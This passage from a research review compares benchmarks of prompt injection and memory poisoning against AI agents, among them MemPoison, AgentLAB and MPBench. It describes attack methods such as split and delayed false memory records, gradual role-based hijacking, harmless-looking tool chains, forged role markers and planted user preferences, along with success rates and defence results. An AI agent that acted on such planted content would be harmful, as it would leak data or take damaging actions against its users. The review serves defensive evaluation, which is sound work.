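| Detector | Recognisable attacks caught | Other attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
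| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

Every detector did worse on texts that read like ordinary facts or records than on recognisable attacks, but grouping the recognisable attacks together may hide differences among them. The paper's example of repetition repeats a false claim about login checks several times and contains no command, so a detector that catches explicit commands could easily miss it.

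The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors on memory attacks. They conclude that this didn't meaningfully help and that the weakness is structural. That seems right for PromptArmor, whose overall detection rate fell from 67.67% to 61.60%. But PIGuard, a very small classifier, caught 46.66% of the less recognisable attacks, up from 18.34%, though it then also flagged 5.33% of harmless texts. Some of its weakness evidently came from its training data. It still missed more than half of these attacks, even though nobody had tuned the payloads to evade it.

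### Records that become harmful together or later

*MemPoison* (July 2026) is a benchmark, unlike the attack of the same name. Gao and colleagues filtered 12,760 generated cases down to 1,227, partly by hand. The attacker can plant text through a user's messages, a tool result or a message from another agent. The researchers tested three kinds of memory store and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran each case five times.

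The cases have three levels. At the first, a single record is enough to do harm, such as a claim that the company's software now lives at the attacker's address. At the second, the attacker splits the claim into three records: one that there are two environments for running the software, one that the new environment is faster, and one with its address. At the third, a record such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end financial report does nothing until that task comes up.

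The table gives the share of later responses that matched the attacker's goal, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Triggered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Model judges each record before saving | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
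| Several defences combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks run before a record is saved have a structural blind spot for split and triggered records. The results support this fairly well for split records, since both checks stopped nearly three-quarters or more of the single-record attacks but only a little over half of the split ones.

The evidence on triggered records is much weaker. These attacks already had the highest success rate without a defence, which partly explains their higher rate with one. The model that judged each record stopped about 75% of triggered attacks and 73% of single-record attacks. The similar rates aren't surprising, since an instruction to copy an outsider on a financial report looks suspicious when the agent saves it, even if it does nothing until the end of the month. A better test of the blind spot would use triggered records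 that look harmless when the agent reads them.

To see whether records depend on each other, the researchers remove them and rerun the task. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much the response changes without record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ how much it changes without both $i$ and $j$. They define the interaction between the two as

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose a full change counts as 1. If the attack needs both records, removing either one undoes it, and $\Omega_{ij} = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the two records contain the same false claim, removing only one changes nothing, and $\Omega_{ij} = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The split attacks averaged 0.176, so the records depended on each other to some extent.

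A defender may therefore need to keep out only one piece. This probably explains why giving less weight to unreliable sources cut the success of split attacks by two-thirds but barely affected single records. Split attacks also often failed without a filter. In tests of defences that act before saving, the agent saved the pieces but didn't retrieve all of them in 38.59% of cases. Duplicate records are harder to defend against, as they were for Ahad and colleagues' method of removing one document at a time.

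Most of the defences had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. Accuracy without an attack was 94.40% with no defence and 93.77% with the combined defence. A standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability reduced accuracy to 61.28% and stopped hardly any attacks. As with MPBench, the attack texts were fixed in advance, so the low success rates against the combined defence are weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

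### Tests of how memories form and whether an agent can remove them

MPBench and Gao and colleagues' benchmark both begin with harmful text that someone has written. An attacker might also influence what an agent learns from its experience. *MemForm* (October 2026) includes attacks that depend on the timing of events, while the set of events stays the same. One of these works only if the agent updates its memory in a certain way. Reprocessing events in a batch nearly eliminated it, though only in tests with short histories. *MemForm* covers just two versions of one memory design and does not establish what drawbacks batch processing would have for an agent with a long history.

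*MemSecBench* (2026) also tests repair after an attack. It scores an agent at seven checkpoints as it writes a poisoned memory, acts on it and then tries to forget it. The request to forget is neutral and the same in every case, so it doesn't reveal which record is poisoned. The scoring also includes what the agent preserves, because wiping the whole memory would remove everything useful along with the poison.

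### AgentLAB and attacks over many turns

These memory benchmarks use payloads written in advance. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker adapt as the agent responds. One model plans the attack, another writes and revises the messages or planted texts, and a third judges whether the attack is working. The benchmark has 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments.

It covers five kinds of attack. In the first two, the attacker is the agent's user:

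- Intent hijacking uses a false role and a gradual build-up. In one example, a supposed auditor starts with a question about supplier emails, moves on to fraud controls, and by the fifth message has the agent deleting emails across the whole organisation.
- Tool chaining splits a harmful task into tool calls that each look harmless.
- Objective drifting changes the agent's priorities through the pages it reads. A shopping agent told to keep costs low chose a $49.99 shirt over a suitable one at $13.71 after reading planted praise for premium products.
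- Task injection leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through a plausible intermediate step, such as a search of the mailbox.
- Memory poisoning plants false preferences that affect a later session.

The table gives attack success rates.

| Agent's model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
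| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall success rate of 69.9% and repeats it as about 70% in the text, but the average of the model's five rates is 60.2%. The 69.9% is probably a misprint, because the printed overall rate matches the average for the other five models.

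Tool chaining was the most successful attack on every model, but it doesn't require the agent to trust anyone. Intent hijacking is much closer to the example of the fraudster who introduces a colleague in billing, and its success rates were lower and more varied. In this attack too, the attacker types user messages rather than sending emails.

Jiang and colleagues argue that longer attacks work better than a single injected message. Their longer attack, task injection, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 21.5% of cases, while a well-known fixed message succeeded in 2.08%. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were much closer, at 43.1% and 41.0%, and neither attack ever worked on Claude. But the attacker using task injection could also rewrite the planted texts over five rounds while seeing the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. The planted texts in the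 paper's example also contain forged role markers, which on their own greatly increased success in the ChatInject experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from spreading the attack over several steps.

### False preferences in AgentLAB

In AgentLAB's memory attack, the attacker first writes statements of at most 15 words that look like the user's preferences, and hides them in emails, code comments or product descriptions. A judge scores how well each one is disguised, and the attacker revises those that score below 3.5 out of 5. In a later session, the user asks for something risky that the agent would normally refuse or handle with care, and the planted preferences make the request seem routine.

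In one example, the agent has false memories that the user often automates uploads and keeps private files in a separate folder. The user later asks the agent to post each line of a file as a tweet. One line contains a social security number, and the agent posts it.

Task injection never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but memory poisoning succeeded in 38.8% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were also more vulnerable to memory poisoning. Testing these agents only for injection within a task would have badly underestimated the risk. The researchers checked that GPT-5.1 refused the harmful tasks without poisoning, but other models might have carried out some of them anyway, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also report one success rate for the entire attack, so the results don't show whether an agent resisted by not saving the false preference or by saving it and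 then ignoring it.

Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against the attacks that come through outside content. One was a classifier that scans tool output for malicious instructions. The other repeated the user's request at every round.

| Agent's model | Task injection, no defence | Task injection, classifier | Memory poisoning, no defence | Memory poisoning, classifier | Memory poisoning, repeated request |
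|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 12.7% | 63.3% | 31.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 2.8% | 51.3% | 38.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 13.8% | 67.3% | 55.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 32.7% | 8.1% |

The paper concludes that defences built for single-turn attacks don't reliably stop long ones. This holds for memory poisoning, where the classifier helped much less on most models. But the classifier was very effective against task injection, even though the attacker had spread the payload over several texts. Forged role markers and instructions are much easier for a classifier to detect than a short statement about the user's habits.

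### Developers' own results

Developers publish their safety test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states in its summary that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. This comparison can help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how often an attack succeeds or whether a false memory would survive into the next session.

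Opus 5.5 did worse when the user was the attacker. Of the models Anthropic tested as agents without its product safeguards, it refused malicious requests least often. In multi-turn conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. These tests cover people who want help with something harmful, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would respond to a fraudster who gradually wins its trust and then asks for an ordinary payment.

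Opus 5.5 is also no longer the newest Claude model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Choosing and comparing tests

The table compares seven tests. It includes Yang and colleagues' *MemoryDojo* and Uchibeke's *APort Vault*, the contest with the payment agent.

| Test | Route | Attacker's access | Sessions and turns | Adaptive attacks | Defences tested |
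|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results, including forged markers if the tester adds them | Emails, files and other content the agent reads | One session, one user task | Not in the original cases | Several relatively simple ones, with others in later studies |
| InjecAgent | As for AgentDojo | One tool result | One session | Not in the original cases | Added by later studies |
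| MPBench, by Dash and colleagues | Memory | Outside content, with no knowledge of the model | Two sessions | No | Four detectors |
| MemPoison, by Gao and colleagues | Memory | User messages, tool results or other agents' messages | One or more writes, then a later task | No | Twelve, including one combination |
| AgentLAB, by Jiang and colleagues | Many-turn pressure and memory, with forged markers in some texts | User messages or outside content, sometimes with sight of the agent's reasoning | Up to 20 turns, and a later session for memory | Yes, to the agent's behaviour | Four |
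| MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues | Memory | One tool result | 3 to 60 sessions | Tuned to the memory system | None |
| APort Vault, by Uchibeke | Many-turn pressure and forged tool results | User messages | One conversation | Yes in the contest, no in the replay | A check on each payment |

Success rates from different rows can't reliably be used to rank agents, because the tests define success differently. For example, three of the memory results are almost identical but measure different outcomes. In MPBench, HERMES saved the poison 66.67% of the time, whether or not it ever acted on it. In MemPoison, GPT-5's later response matched the attacker's goal 66.87% of the time. In AgentLAB, Gemini 3 Flash completed a harmful task 67.3% of the time, after an attacker had revised the false memories over several rounds.

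Write rates from different tests may not be comparable. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues count a payload as written if any fragment of it is stored, while in MPBench, Dash and colleagues require the whole instruction or an equivalent paraphrase. The same memory store could therefore score higher in *MemoryDojo*.

A company can still compare agents within one row if the model, the memory settings and the attacker's number of attempts stay the same. The right row depends on which route the company is worried about. An office assistant that reads strangers' email and keeps a memory needs a test that spans at least two sessions, while a customer-service agent with no memory needs one that runs a long conversation with an attacker who adapts.

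None of the seven tests includes an altered template file among its standard cases, although Fogel and colleagues showed that a tester can install one and then run AgentDojo. The tests cover planted sources least. AgentLAB's shopping attack comes closest, but it inserts the attacker's text into pages the agent is already reading. It doesn't test whether a false document would rank above the genuine ones in a company's own search, which a fraudster with access to the shared folder would need first.
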